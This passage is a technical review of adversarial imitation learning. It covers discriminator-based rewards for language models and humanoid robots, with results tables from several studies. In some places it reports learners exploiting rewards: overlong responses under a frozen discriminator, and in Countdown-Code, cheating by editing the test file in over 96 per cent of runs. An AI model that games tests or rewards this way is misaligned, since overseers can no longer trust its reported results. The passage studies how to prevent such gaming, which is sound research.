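A program can check answers to mathematics problems and programming exercises, so researchers can use them to test directly whether a discriminator's reward follows correctness. Starting in late 2025, several groups applied adversarial imitation to such tasks and to open-ended writing. The learner is a language model, the expert is a stronger model or a person, and each sample is a prompt and a response.

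The discriminator usually gives the whole response one score. The learner trains on these scores with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several responses to the same prompt, often eight, and makes those with above-average scores more likely. A quirk affects this comparison only if it varies within the group, as length can, because an amount added equally to every score cancels out. Some versions also divide each score's difference from the average by the spread of the group's scores. When all the responses are equally correct, small differences in style can then determine the whole update.

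### Imitating a model that returns only text

Companies that sell access to a language model often return its text but not its token probabilities. The usual way to imitate such a model is to fine-tune on its responses, which is behavioural cloning applied to text. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, added a discriminator and called the method generative adversarial distillation (GAD).

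Their expert was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, which answered 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The learners were five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The discriminator starts as a copy of the learner with an extra layer that outputs a score, and it trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Its loss is

−log σ(score of the expert's response − score of the learner's response)

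where σ is the sigmoid function. The score plays the part of the logit. Ma and colleagues prove that its ideal value is the logarithm of the density ratio, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Training begins with one pass of ordinary fine-tuning, during which the discriminator also learns, followed by two adversarial passes.

GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each test prompt, then graded that answer and the learner's from 1 to 10. The reported score is the learner's grade as a percentage of the two grades combined, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. The table gives scores and average response lengths for the largest learner on held-out chatbot prompts and on Vicuna, a separate set of 80 questions.

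| Model | Chatbot score | Chatbot tokens | Vicuna score | Vicuna tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner before training | 50.0 | 322 | 50.0 | 475 |
| Fine-tuned on the expert's text | 50.6 | 319 | 49.7 | 403 |
| GAD | 52.1 | 439 | 51.6 | 500 |
| Expert | 51.7 | 329 | 49.9 | 379 |

GAD outscored fine-tuning for all five learners on all four test sets. Human raters evaluated three of the learners and preferred GAD's responses more than half the time in almost every comparison.

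Longer responses may explain part of the gain, but they can't explain all of it. On the chatbot prompts, GAD made responses 11 to 36 per cent longer than before training, and the largest learner's responses were a third longer than the expert's. GPT-4o was told to consider "level of detail", which may favour long answers. On Vicuna, though, the smallest learner's score rose from 47.3 before training to 49.4 after GAD, while its average response length went from 521 tokens to 518.

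Ye and colleagues saved a checkpoint of the learner every 50 steps and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose responses were of acceptable length. This is a sensible way to choose a model to use, but it means the reported results don't show how far length drifted during training.

The GAD paper says that GAD transfers the expert's "global stylistic characteristics". The fine-tuned learner shared more short word sequences with the expert than the GAD learner did, yet scored lower, so GAD didn't work by copying the expert's phrases. It is harder to tell whether GAD improved the content or the presentation, because GPT-4o's grade and the raters' preferences both reflect a mix of the two.

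Ma and colleagues later retrained GAD and scored it with three other judges. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen learner, its average lead over fine-tuning was 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points under the three judges. With a Llama learner, the lead was between 1.1 and 2.4 points. GAD therefore led under every judge, but its advantage was small and varied with the judge.

### Freezing the discriminator

Ye and colleagues also tested a fixed reward. They fine-tuned a learner on the expert's text, trained a discriminator on that learner's responses, then froze the discriminator and trained the learner on its scores. After about 300 steps, the learner was exploiting the reward with responses of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the expert's average on the chatbot prompts. GAD, which kept training its discriminator, did not show this reward exploitation.

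The frozen discriminator was probably trained on very few extremely long responses, so training did little to determine their scores. Frozen AIRL rewards failed in a similar way when new policies took transitions that the original learner had not. It is less likely that the discriminator learned to treat length as a sign of the expert, since fine-tuned learners averaged about 320 tokens and the expert 329.

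Continuing to train the discriminator can correct this fault. Once the learner's data contain many overly long responses, length distinguishes the learner from the expert, so the discriminator gives long responses lower scores. But if the learner then stops writing them, they disappear from the discriminator's training data, and the fault can return.

Ma and colleagues, at Meta AI, address this by keeping old learner responses in the discriminator's data. Their pool holds the latest 4,096 comparisons, about 16 steps' worth, and supplies half of each discriminator training batch. The learner still trains only on new responses. They give the example of a learner that switches from inventing answers to refusing to answer. A discriminator trained only on the refusals gets little information about invented answers, although the learner could easily go back to them.

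The change raised average scores 1.0 to 2.0 points above GAD's, with gains for both learners, under all three judges and on all four test sets. These 24 comparisons share prompts and a grading rubric, so they are far from independent. In one run of 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy on new pairs fell below chance once instead of six times.

On average, the discriminator still identified the expert's response in about 90 per cent of pairs, with or without the pool. The learners therefore never came close to matching the expert, and the guarantee for matched behaviour doesn't apply to them. The study doesn't show which differences the discriminator used. It could have used mistakes, wording or both, and a pool of old responses preserves differences of either kind.

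The pool also changed how the reward ranked responses. Ma and colleagues scored the same eight responses to each of 128 prompts with the final discriminators from GAD and from their own method. The average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.80, so the discriminators ranked some responses differently even though both were trained with the same expert.

### Labels that depend on the answer

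Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that labelling all expert text positive and all learner text negative encourages a discriminator to separate styles instead of judging reasoning. Their method, R-AIRL, changes the labels. (Despite its name, it uses an ordinary classifier, without the term for the learner's own probabilities that defines AIRL.)

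The positive examples are the expert's solutions and learner solutions that reach the same final answer as the expert's. The negative examples are learner solutions with a different answer and expert solutions with planted errors. Both sets contain expert and learner solutions, so if the learner reaches the expert's answer about half the time, knowing who wrote a solution does little to predict its label.

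For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with human-written solutions, a program inserts the errors by changing a number slightly, reversing an arithmetic operator, or swapping the final answer with an intermediate result. For medical questions and for MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, ChatGPT-5.2 writes a plausible argument for each wrong option. Those arguments could introduce their own quirk if ChatGPT's wording differs from that of the genuine solutions.

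An experiment in the paper's appendix isolates the effect of the labels. Fanconi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter learner on GSM8K with plain source labels, then with answer agreement, and then with answer agreement and one kind of planted error. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The last column is the gain in accuracy from generating several solutions and keeping the one with the highest reward. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

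| Training labels | Learner's accuracy | AUROC | Gain from reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain expert against learner | 31 | 62 | 4 |
| Answer agreement | 56 | 77 | 8 |
| Agreement and altered numbers | 58 | 78 | 10 |
| Agreement and swapped numbers | 56 | 84 | 15 |
| Agreement and altered operators | 56 | 85 | 18 |

Answer agreement accounts for nearly all the improvement in the learner. The planted errors made the reward better at ranking solutions but hardly affected the policy trained on it. The reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 under plain labels to 0.47 with agreement and 0.54 with the full set of errors, while its correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11. These correlations are the most direct evidence that plain labels favour style, though they come from one small model on one dataset. Even in this experiment, the plain discriminator had learned something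 about correctness, as its AUROC of 62 shows.

However, checking answer agreement is close to marking against an answer key. R-AIRL therefore shows that a text classifier can learn correctness from labels that mostly track it, which is less surprising than learning it from labels that record only who wrote the text. Fanconi and colleagues also trained learners directly on whether the final answer was right, and this beat the best version of R-AIRL in all nine combinations of learner and dataset.

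Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build correctness into the data in a related way. They present their method, *rePIRL*, as learning a reward from expert solutions alone, but it also checks the learner's final answers and counts only the failed attempts as negative examples.

### A reward that ranks well can still train badly

R-AIRL can apply its classifier to the last token of a solution, to every fifteenth token or to every token. With the best option for each case, it beat fine-tuning on expert solutions in seven of nine cases. The largest gains were on GSM8K, where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen learner reached 85.8 per cent with the last-token reward, compared with 70.1 per cent with fine-tuning. The two cases where R-AIRL did worse both used the Llama learner.

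The same Qwen learner reached only 38.4 per cent on GSM8K when the classifier scored every token. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the reward noisier. In some runs, the reward kept rising but accuracy did not.

The failed run's reward still contained information about correctness. When the weakened learner generated 16 solutions per problem, picking the one with the highest reward raised accuracy from 38.4 to 55.7 per cent. The reward's AUROC was 71, against 70 for the last-token reward that had trained the learner well. The two figures come from different learners' solutions, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a reward's ranking ability is a poor guide to how it will behave in training. Ranking uses solutions that the learner already produces, whereas training pushes the learner towards whatever scores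 highest, even if it is incorrect.

Across all the trained learners, reranking 16 solutions by reward helped in 26 of 27 settings, with gains of 0.1 to 17.4 points. Majority voting, a baseline that needs no reward, takes the most common answer. With the fine-tuned Qwen learner on GSM8K, voting over 16 answers gained 15.6 points, while choosing by reward gained between 8.3 and 11.3. With only two solutions, voting gained 0.3 points and choosing by reward gained about 6.

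The rewards also worked with a different learner and on different datasets. Fanconi and colleagues took rewards trained with two other models, a Llama and a smaller Qwen, and used them to rerank the 7-billion-parameter Qwen learner's solutions. They tested each reward on the dataset it was trained on and on the other two. Reranking improved accuracy in all 18 combinations of reward and test dataset. For example, rewards trained on MMLU-Pro added 7.7 and 8.8 points on GSM8K. The largest transfer gains, 12.1 and 13.0, exactly equal the gains from rewards trained on GSM8K, which may be a copying error. A reward that relied on one learner's habits would be unlikely to transfer like this, although some marks of a careful solution, such as complete working, may be common to all the datasets.

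To test whether the reward could locate a mistake, the researchers changed one number or operator in correct GSM8K solutions, left the final answer alone and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. This resembles a contrast set, because nearly all the wording stays the same. With the Llama discriminator that scored every token, the drop came within one token of the error 65.8 per cent of the time, against 12.1 per cent by chance. The study's highest figure, 86.1 per cent, uses a wider window in which chance is 56 per cent. However, the discriminators had been trained on planted errors of the same kinds, and the paper gives only individual examples for natural mistakes.

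### Small edits that don't fix the bug

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested what a discriminator contributes without any check on correctness. They gave a 7-billion-parameter learner faulty Python programs to repair, with 22,000 human repairs as demonstrations. People usually fix a bug with a small edit. A learner rewarded only for passing the tests became more accurate but tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite an instruction in its prompt not to.

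A learner rewarded only by the discriminator made small, human-like edits, but its accuracy did not improve. Damani and colleagues conclude that edit style is easier to learn from demonstrations than correctness, because the size of an edit is easy to see, while judging correctness requires working out whether the program now runs properly.

An ideal discriminator would not have this difficulty. The human repairs presumably pass their tests, while about half of the learner's repairs failed at the start. A failing program would then have a density ratio of zero, and the ideal reward would penalise it as heavily as possible. The gripper's colour misleads even a perfect discriminator. Here the objective favours correctness, but the network seems unable to detect it. A stronger network, or one that could run the programs, might have done better.

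Damani and colleagues' own method, VARL, gives each part of the job to a different component:

reward = pass × D(φ(response), prompt)

Here "pass" is 1 if the response passes an automatic check (the verifier) and 0 if it fails. The feature map φ selects what the discriminator receives. In bug fixing, it removes the learner's reasoning and leaves the repaired program. Multiplying by "pass" gives a failed repair a score of zero, however human it looks. Of the learner's responses, the discriminator trains only on those that pass, so it can't use failure to tell the sources apart.

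The gate also restricts the choice of reward formula, because failed repairs get a reward of 0. If the reward were the logit of D, a correct repair with D = 0.2 would get −1.39, less than a failed one. VARL uses D itself, which is always positive. VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent, about as much as training on the tests alone, and kept edits close in size to human edits.

### When style is the goal

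In fiction, many properties that count as quirks in a mathematics solution are part of the expert's skill. Damani and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter learner on 25,000 popular human stories from Reddit. A language model, rather than a strict verifier, judged whether each generated story was better than a human one.

Training on the judge alone raised the learner's win rate but narrowed its style. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone and about 30 per cent were overwritten, compared with a tenth and almost none of the human stories. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 per cent, slightly less than training on the judge alone. Its stories were more varied and closer to the human ones in tone, pacing and other features. In this case, the researchers wanted the discriminator to be sensitive to style.

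But the discriminator still needed guidance on what to compare. In the main experiment, another language model condensed each story into short notes on plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, and the discriminator saw only the notes. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full text instead, it relied heavily on story length. The learner's stories swung between longer and shorter during training, and they won less often with the judge. One would expect such swings when a learner overshoots a target length and the next discriminator penalises the opposite error.

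Besides hiding length, the notes included comments on plot holes, emotional impact and clichés, so the discriminator was relying partly on another model's opinion of the story. Its success doesn't show that a discriminator would detect those qualities from the text alone.

Style was also useful in a task where the verifier had a flaw. In Countdown-Code, the learner must combine numbers to reach a target, but it also returns the test file and can cheat by editing it. Learners trained only on the test result cheated more than 96 per cent of the time, even with a penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model. VARL cut this to 1 per cent and raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 per cent. Edited test files are easy to spot and rare in the demonstrations, so once cheating became common, the discriminator could use them to tell the learner from the expert. Training with a discriminator but no verifier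 also led to little cheating, but it did not make the learner meaningfully better at arithmetic.

The learner didn't copy the expert exactly. About 10 per cent of the demonstrations contained the same cheat, and the learner cheated about a tenth as often. If most of the demonstrations had contained the cheat, the same mechanism would presumably have encouraged it.

### A critic that reasons before it compares

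RARO, the method introduced in *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), is the main evidence that plain source labels can teach correctness. Its discriminator, which the paper calls a critic, is a language model that reasons step by step before giving a verdict. Given a question and two answers, one from the expert and one from the learner, it picks the expert's or declares a tie. The same network serves as both critic and learner, and is trained in both roles by reinforcement learning.

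The critic receives a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer and a smaller reward for declaring a tie. If the reward for a tie is 0.55, the critic should declare one whenever its chance of identifying the expert's answer is below 55 per cent. The learner receives 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and part of that reward when the critic declares a tie. Without ties, the critic would have to guess at random once the learner matched the expert, and the learner's reward would depend on those guesses.

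Cai and colleagues tested this on a version of Countdown in which four numbers must make 24, on general mathematics problems from the DeepMath dataset, and on poetry. The table compares RARO with fine-tuning, the best other method without a verifier, and reinforcement learning on correct answers. All figures are percentages, and those for poetry show how often GPT-5 preferred the learner's poem to the expert's.

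| Task and learner size | Fine-tuning | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9 | 5.9 | 25.0 | not applicable |

On Countdown, the reward from RARO's critic was almost as good as a verifier's. It helps that the critic receives only the answers, without the learner's reasoning. A Countdown answer is a line of arithmetic, so it is easy to check and leaves little room for style. On DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as solving the problem, RARO fell about nine points short of training on correct answers.

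Removing the critic's reasoning cut the smallest learner's DeepMath accuracy from 41.3 to 35.9 per cent, about the same as fine-tuning. That fits the idea that a critic has to work through a problem to reward correct answers. But removing the store of past answers cut accuracy to 35.4 per cent, and showing the critic one answer at a time cut it to 36.9 per cent, so reasoning was not the only essential part.

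The critic could also choose among the learner's own answers in a knockout tournament. With 16 answers per question, this raised the smallest learner's accuracy from 41.3 to 53.6 per cent. All the answers came from the learner, so the critic couldn't choose between them by detecting their source. But the network had also been trained to solve problems, and its judgement may have come from that training. A learner trained on correct answers improved at a similar rate with the same procedure.

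### What decides between correctness and style?

A discriminator trained on provenance labels seems to use whichever differences are easiest to detect in its input. This would explain why the bug-fixing discriminator did not improve accuracy. It also fits RARO's results, which would be hard to explain if such discriminators always learned style. In Countdown, a wrong sum is easy to detect and there is little else to use. In a repaired program, the size of the edit is much easier to detect than a remaining bug. In a whole story, length is easier to detect than plot or character.

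On this view, designers can steer the discriminator towards correctness by changing the labels, as R-AIRL does, by removing distracting material from the input, as RARO and VARL do, or by giving the discriminator the means to check an answer. Making the discriminator larger may not be enough. When Ye and colleagues replaced a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one and kept the learner the same, the learner's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8. They attribute the drop to an imbalance between the two networks. One would also expect a drop if the larger discriminator were better at detecting the source of a text but no better at judging its quality.

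The account remains partly conjecture because the studies differ in too many ways. RARO combines a reasoning critic, paired answers, ties and short inputs, and its experiments don't include a plain classifier on the same short answers with everything else unchanged. The learners are also small, at 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and a stronger model might detect errors these discriminators missed.

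GAD's discriminator would be the easiest to test. Researchers could have it score several responses by the same learner to questions with known answers, and calculate how often a correct response outscores a wrong one of similar length. Since every response would come from the same source, a result near 50 per cent would mean that the reward contained little information about correctness, however much the judges liked the final model.

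## How can a discriminator be kept from using quirks?

In the language-model studies, researchers changed the labels or hid parts of the text to steer their discriminators towards correctness. Robotics researchers have tried both approaches, and have also limited what the discriminator can learn and removed information about the source from its internal features. Each method requires the designer to know or assume something in advance.

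### Limiting what the discriminator can learn

*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) restricts how much information about a sample reaches the discriminator's final layer.

1. An encoder network turns each sample into a bell-shaped distribution over 128 numbers, with its own centre and spread.
2. The final layer classifies a random draw from that distribution.
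3. A penalty measures how far these distributions are, on average, from one standard bell curve. If every sample had the standard curve, the draws would carry no information about the sample.
4. The penalty's weight rises when the average exceeds a budget and falls when it is below.

Peng and colleagues set the budget at 0.5, which is too low for the discriminator to separate two equally common sources perfectly. The final layer therefore receives overlapping inputs from the two sources, and the learner gets graded feedback instead of a D near zero everywhere.

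They also tried a gradient penalty, which raises the discriminator's loss when its output changes steeply with small changes in its input. The table gives the average error in a simulated humanoid's joint angles, in radians, after it learned each skill from a single recording.

| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
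| GAIL, noise added to inputs | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| GAIL, gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Bottleneck and gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-written reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck cut GAIL's error by half or more on four of the five skills. GAIL with the bottleneck was also the only one of three methods that learned running from video. Saliency maps showed that its discriminator responded to coherent patches around the character, while plain GAIL's map had less structure. The maps can't show whether those patches mattered because of the character's gait or its appearance.

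Peng and colleagues then added the bottleneck to AIRL, learned rewards in two mazes, and trained new policies in mirror images of those mazes. In the harder maze, AIRL scored about zero with or without a gradient penalty. Adding the bottleneck alone raised the score to 74, and adding both the bottleneck and the gradient penalty raised it to 157, slightly above the expert's 153. But the same network with the information limit switched off scored 62, and results varied by more than 30 points between runs. Much of the bottleneck's gain in that maze may therefore have come from the added noise or the changed network.

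None of these experiments included a deliberately planted quirk, and nothing in the bottleneck favours task features over quirks. Peng and colleagues say that the compressed representation models the "most discerning differences" between the two sources. In the earlier example, brightness provides 0.21 bits of information about a sample's source and success provides 0.15 when the learner succeeds half the time. Once the learner succeeds 85 per cent of the time, success provides only 0.004 bits. A discriminator with room for just one of these features would distinguish the sources best by keeping brightness at both stages.

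This fits Żołna and colleagues' earlier objection that a simpler discriminator could depend even more on the gripper's colour. They add that a discriminator has to detect the red block's position to reward lifting. A limit that hid the other blocks' positions would probably hide the red block's position too.

Limiting how steeply a discriminator's output can change can also favour a quirk. Suppose the distance between two images is the square root of the summed squared changes in their values. In a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels with values between 0 and 1, brightening every value by 0.1 gives a distance of 11.1. Moving a block of 6 by 6 pixels to a new place changes 216 values, and if each changes by 0.5, the distance is 7.3. A discriminator whose logit can rise by at most 1 per unit of distance could therefore respond more to the brightness change than to lifting the block.

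The tiny classifier on random features that Żołna and colleagues tested follows a 2018 proposal by Reed and colleagues. Another version uses features from the learner's critic, the network that predicts future reward, but it didn't beat behavioural cloning when extra blocks were in view. Using the critic's features is also risky because the critic learns to predict the discriminator's reward. If that reward depends on a quirk, the critic's features probably represent the quirk as well.

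### Which regularisers mattered in a large comparison

Orsini and colleagues included seven ways of regularising the discriminator in their sweep of more than half a million agents. Spectral normalisation did best overall. Gradient penalties did only slightly worse, as did two standard tools from supervised learning: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and weight decay, which shrinks its weights. Regularisation made little or no difference on the four easiest tasks, but it helped more on the humanoid and on tasks with a simulated hand.

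The ranking depended partly on other settings. Without any regulariser, the best learning rate for the discriminator was one millionth, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. Training the discriminator slowly may therefore regularise it.

Orsini and colleagues had demonstrations from both a person and a trained policy for two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. Regularisation helped more with the human demonstrations. Smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and withholding the expert's actions also improved results with human demonstrations, although including actions usually helped with machine-made ones.

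Orsini and colleagues suggest that discriminators overfit more easily to people's idiosyncrasies. The person could end a demonstration when they judged the task complete, while every learner episode lasted exactly 200 steps. The learner may have had to make similar movements at a different speed, which would change its actions and create a quirk it couldn't fully copy. But the study measured policies' scores, not what the discriminators had learned, and it had human data for only two tasks. It is better evidence that machine-made demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones than that any particular regulariser removes quirks.

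### Removing information about the source

Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, studied learners that watch an expert from a different camera angle or in a differently coloured scene. The early layers of their discriminator feed two classifiers, one that separates expert from non-expert behaviour and one that identifies the environment. During training, the environment classifier's error signal changes sign when it reaches these early layers. This technique, called gradient reversal, pushes the layers towards features that help recognise expert behaviour but not the environment.

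Besides the usual two datasets, the method needs recordings of non-expert behaviour in the expert's environment, which Stadie and colleagues collected. Without them, the expert would appear only in recordings from its own environment and the learner only in recordings from the other, so the two classifiers would have identical labels. Removing the information behind one label would then remove the information behind the other. The extra recordings are easy to make in a simulator but may be impossible to get when the demonstrations are old videos.

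In three simulated tasks, gradient reversal was essential for good performance. For a moving point and a simple arm, the expert's and learner's camera angles differed by about 40 degrees. For a balancing pendulum, only the pendulum's colour differed. Stadie and colleagues had found that changing the camera angle as well left the shared features with too little information to solve that task. If the reversal was too weak, the features still identified the environment, and if it was too strong, it destroyed the information about behaviour.

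Żołna and colleagues tried this approach on their simulated arm and found that it didn't adequately keep the discriminator from relying on quirks. They point out that quirks can arise within a single environment, as the memorised block positions did.

### Penalising differences between experts

Another approach is to use several experts and favour features that work equally well for all of them. Ovinnikov and Buhmann add this term to the discriminator's loss for each source of data:

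λ · [d/dw loss(w · logit)]², evaluated at w = 1

The bracket shows whether making all the logits for that source larger or smaller would reduce the loss. The term is zero only when the discriminator is neither overconfident nor underconfident on that source.

For example, suppose one expert's recordings are bright 95 per cent of the time, while another expert's recordings and the learner's are bright half the time. If the two experts supply equal amounts of data, the best pooled logit is 0.37 for a bright sample and −0.60 for a dark one. These logits are too small in magnitude for the first expert, whose ideal logits are 0.64 and −2.30, and too large for the second, whose recordings can't be told from the learner's by brightness. Both penalties are zero only if the discriminator ignores brightness.

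The penalty relies on quirks varying between experts and signs of good performance staying the same. It may discourage the discriminator from using height if one expert lifts the block higher than another, but it does nothing to discourage the use of gripper colour if every expert's gripper is the same colour.

Ovinnikov and Buhmann say the sources don't need explicit labels if the data come from varied settings. But in the brightness example, a penalty computed on the pooled recordings would be zero, because the pooled logits already have the right overall scale. So the benefit described above seems to require someone to separate the sources.

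Ovinnikov and Buhmann tested the penalty on four simulated robots, each with GAIL and AIRL and with two reinforcement-learning algorithms. It raised the average score in all 16 comparisons. For GAIL with SAC on the ant, it raised the score from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304. It also beat a gradient penalty in 15 comparisons. Some gains were small relative to the variation between runs.

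These gains don't show that the penalty removed quirks. According to the paper, its assumption holds when demonstrations come from varied experts or when the learner's data include older policies. PPO uses only recent experience, and the paper describes no variation between experts for these tasks. The penalty still helped in all eight comparisons with PPO, so part of its effect may be ordinary regularisation.

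The navigation task fits the assumption better, because the experts reached the target through different intermediate goals. The results on this task were mixed, and the table lists the penalty strengths that scored worse than no penalty.

| Discriminator updates per round | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.1, 1, 10 |
| 2 | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 | 0.01, 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.01, 0.1, 10 | 0.1, 1 |

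The unregularised version won 16 of the 32 comparisons. With GAIL and two updates per round, it beat every penalty strength and achieved the best score in the experiment. These results don't support Ovinnikov and Buhmann's description of the penalty's effect on this task as consistently positive. The penalty would win seven of the eight rows if the best strength were chosen for each, but that compares the best of four penalised results with a single unregularised one.

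### Successful episodes with the wrong label

Early stopping keeps successful learner episodes rare in the discriminator's data, where they carry the same label as failures. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) call such episodes false negatives in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*. As an alternative to early stopping, they removed these episodes or paired them with something else.

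"Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning" uses BabyAI, a set of grid worlds in which an agent follows written instructions such as "go to the yellow key". As a diagnostic, it uses the true reward to delete successful learner episodes from the discriminator's data, though the learner never receives that reward. Its practical remedy, fake conditioning, keeps the learner's episodes but pairs each with a randomly chosen wrong instruction. An episode that reaches the yellow key is probably a failure when it is paired with an instruction to find a red ball.

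A two-page version of the paper, *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning (Student Abstract)* (2020), gives success rates in per cent. The fractions are the number of demonstrations each method had, divided by the number behavioural cloning needs to solve the task.

| Task and share of demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Successes deleted | Fake conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
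| Go to object, 1/64 | 67.3 | 64.6 | 99.5 | 85.8 |
| Go to object, 1/8 | 90.8 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Pick up object, 1/64 | 65.2 | 59.5 | 94.9 | 89.4 |
| Pick up object, 1/8 | 95.9 | 89.9 | 99.5 | 98.5 |
| Put next to object, 1/64 | 26.8 | 30.7 | 84.2 | 94.8 |
| Put next to object, 1/8 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 99.0 | 99.5 |

Both changes helped a great deal. With the full set of demonstrations, GAIL reached 97 to 99 per cent, so false negatives were most harmful when demonstrations were scarce. This is consistent with the discriminator memorising details. But deleting successes also gives the discriminator information about the true reward, so the improvement doesn't measure the harm from quirks alone.

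Deleting successes wouldn't solve the problem of the recoloured gripper. All the positive examples would still come from the expert and all the negative ones from the learner, so colour would separate them perfectly. Fake conditioning of the learner's episodes has the same weakness.

A variant that uses only the expert's episodes avoids this. The positive examples are demonstrations with their real instructions, and the negative examples are the same demonstrations with wrong ones. The gripper's colour is the same in both sets, so the discriminator can't use it to tell them apart. R-AIRL uses a similar relabelling for text, where both classes contain expert solutions.

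The drawback is that the discriminator never trains on the learner's behaviour, so the learner may find unfamiliar behaviour that earns a high reward by mistake. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues suggest adding a second discriminator that compares expert with learner without using any instruction, but this could bring the gripper's colour back into the reward. Another of their additions is trained only on demonstrations, to tell complete ones from ones cut short.

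Fake conditioning also requires a task with many possible goals, and the wrong instructions have to be plausible. If an instruction mentions an object that isn't in the room, the discriminator can recognise the mismatch from the first frame, whatever the agent does.

### Treating the learner's data as unlabelled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, treat the learner's episodes as a mixture of successes and failures whose labels are unknown. Suppose that a share η of the learner's samples are successes and that these have the same distribution as the expert's samples. The loss on the failures then follows without anyone identifying them:

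(1 − η) · loss(failures as negatives) = loss(learner as negatives) − η · loss(expert as negatives)

A large network can push the right-hand side below zero by memorising the data, although a real loss can't be negative. Xu and Denil therefore stop the estimate from falling below zero, or below a slightly negative limit that allows for noise in small batches. They report that the method outperformed a strengthened version of GAIL by a large margin, and argue that it largely eliminates GAIL's reliance on irrelevant features.

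Orsini and colleagues found that this loss was the best regulariser on their two tasks with human demonstrations, but not overall. Setting η to 0.7 worked well on most tasks. The true value of η starts near zero and rises as the learner improves, so any fixed value is wrong for much of training.

The assumption that successes look like the expert's samples is a more serious problem. Under it, the ideal output is η · p_E(x)/p_L(x), the density ratio multiplied by a constant, so reinterpreting the labels doesn't stop the discriminator from using brightness in the success-and-brightness example. If the learner succeeds 85 per cent of the time and η is 0.4, a failure against a bright background gets an output of 0.51, while a success against a dark background gets 0.04.

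*Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) reverses this assumption. It treats the demonstrations as the unlabelled mixture, because some of them may be poor, and the learner's samples as the class with a known label. Choosing between these methods requires first deciding which dataset is mixed.

### Choosing the inputs for humanoid robots

If the designer knows that a property is irrelevant, the simplest remedy is to withhold it from the discriminator. For example, the discriminators in adversarial motion priors, the style rewards common in humanoid projects, receive data on the body's motion but no camera images, so they can't use lighting or background.

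Even then, the mix of recordings can act as a quirk. Suppose a collection contains nine walking samples for every running sample, while the robot's commands make it run half the time. A perfect discriminator gives running a logit of −1.61 and walking 0.59, regardless of how well the robot runs, so the robot earns less reward when it follows a command to run.

*Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) handles the problem by choosing what its discriminators compare. When the robot leans more than about 37 degrees, a discriminator trained on getting up supplies the reward. Otherwise, a second discriminator compares the robot's motion with walking and running clips, and receives the commanded speed as an extra input. At half of full speed, half of its reference samples come from the running clip and half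 from the walking clip. Both discriminators receive pairs of successive states without the motor commands.

One policy learned from only three reference clips to stand up, walk and run on a real Unitree G1 robot. Lu and colleagues didn't compare it with a policy trained with a single discriminator, so it is unclear how much this design helped. The design also depends on their knowing that tilt separates recovery from ordinary movement and that speed determines which gait is appropriate.

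*Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* describes a method that instead learns which recordings are relevant. It identifies the policy's movements that earned more reward than expected in a given situation, such as turning when the target is behind the robot, and gives similar reference motions more weight. On five simulated tasks, the method achieved higher final returns than an ordinary motion prior. It needed less practice to reach a set level of performance on four of the tasks and the same amount on the fifth. But it learns relevance from the task reward, so someone has to write that reward first.

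### Faults in the reference motion

Withholding images doesn't remove quirks from the movement itself. In *Retargeting Matters*, Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025) studied the step that fits recorded human movement to a robot's body. They converted 21 recordings for the Unitree G1 with three methods and also used Unitree's own conversions. Common faults included body parts passing through one another and sudden jumps in velocity, as well as the sliding and sinking feet described earlier.

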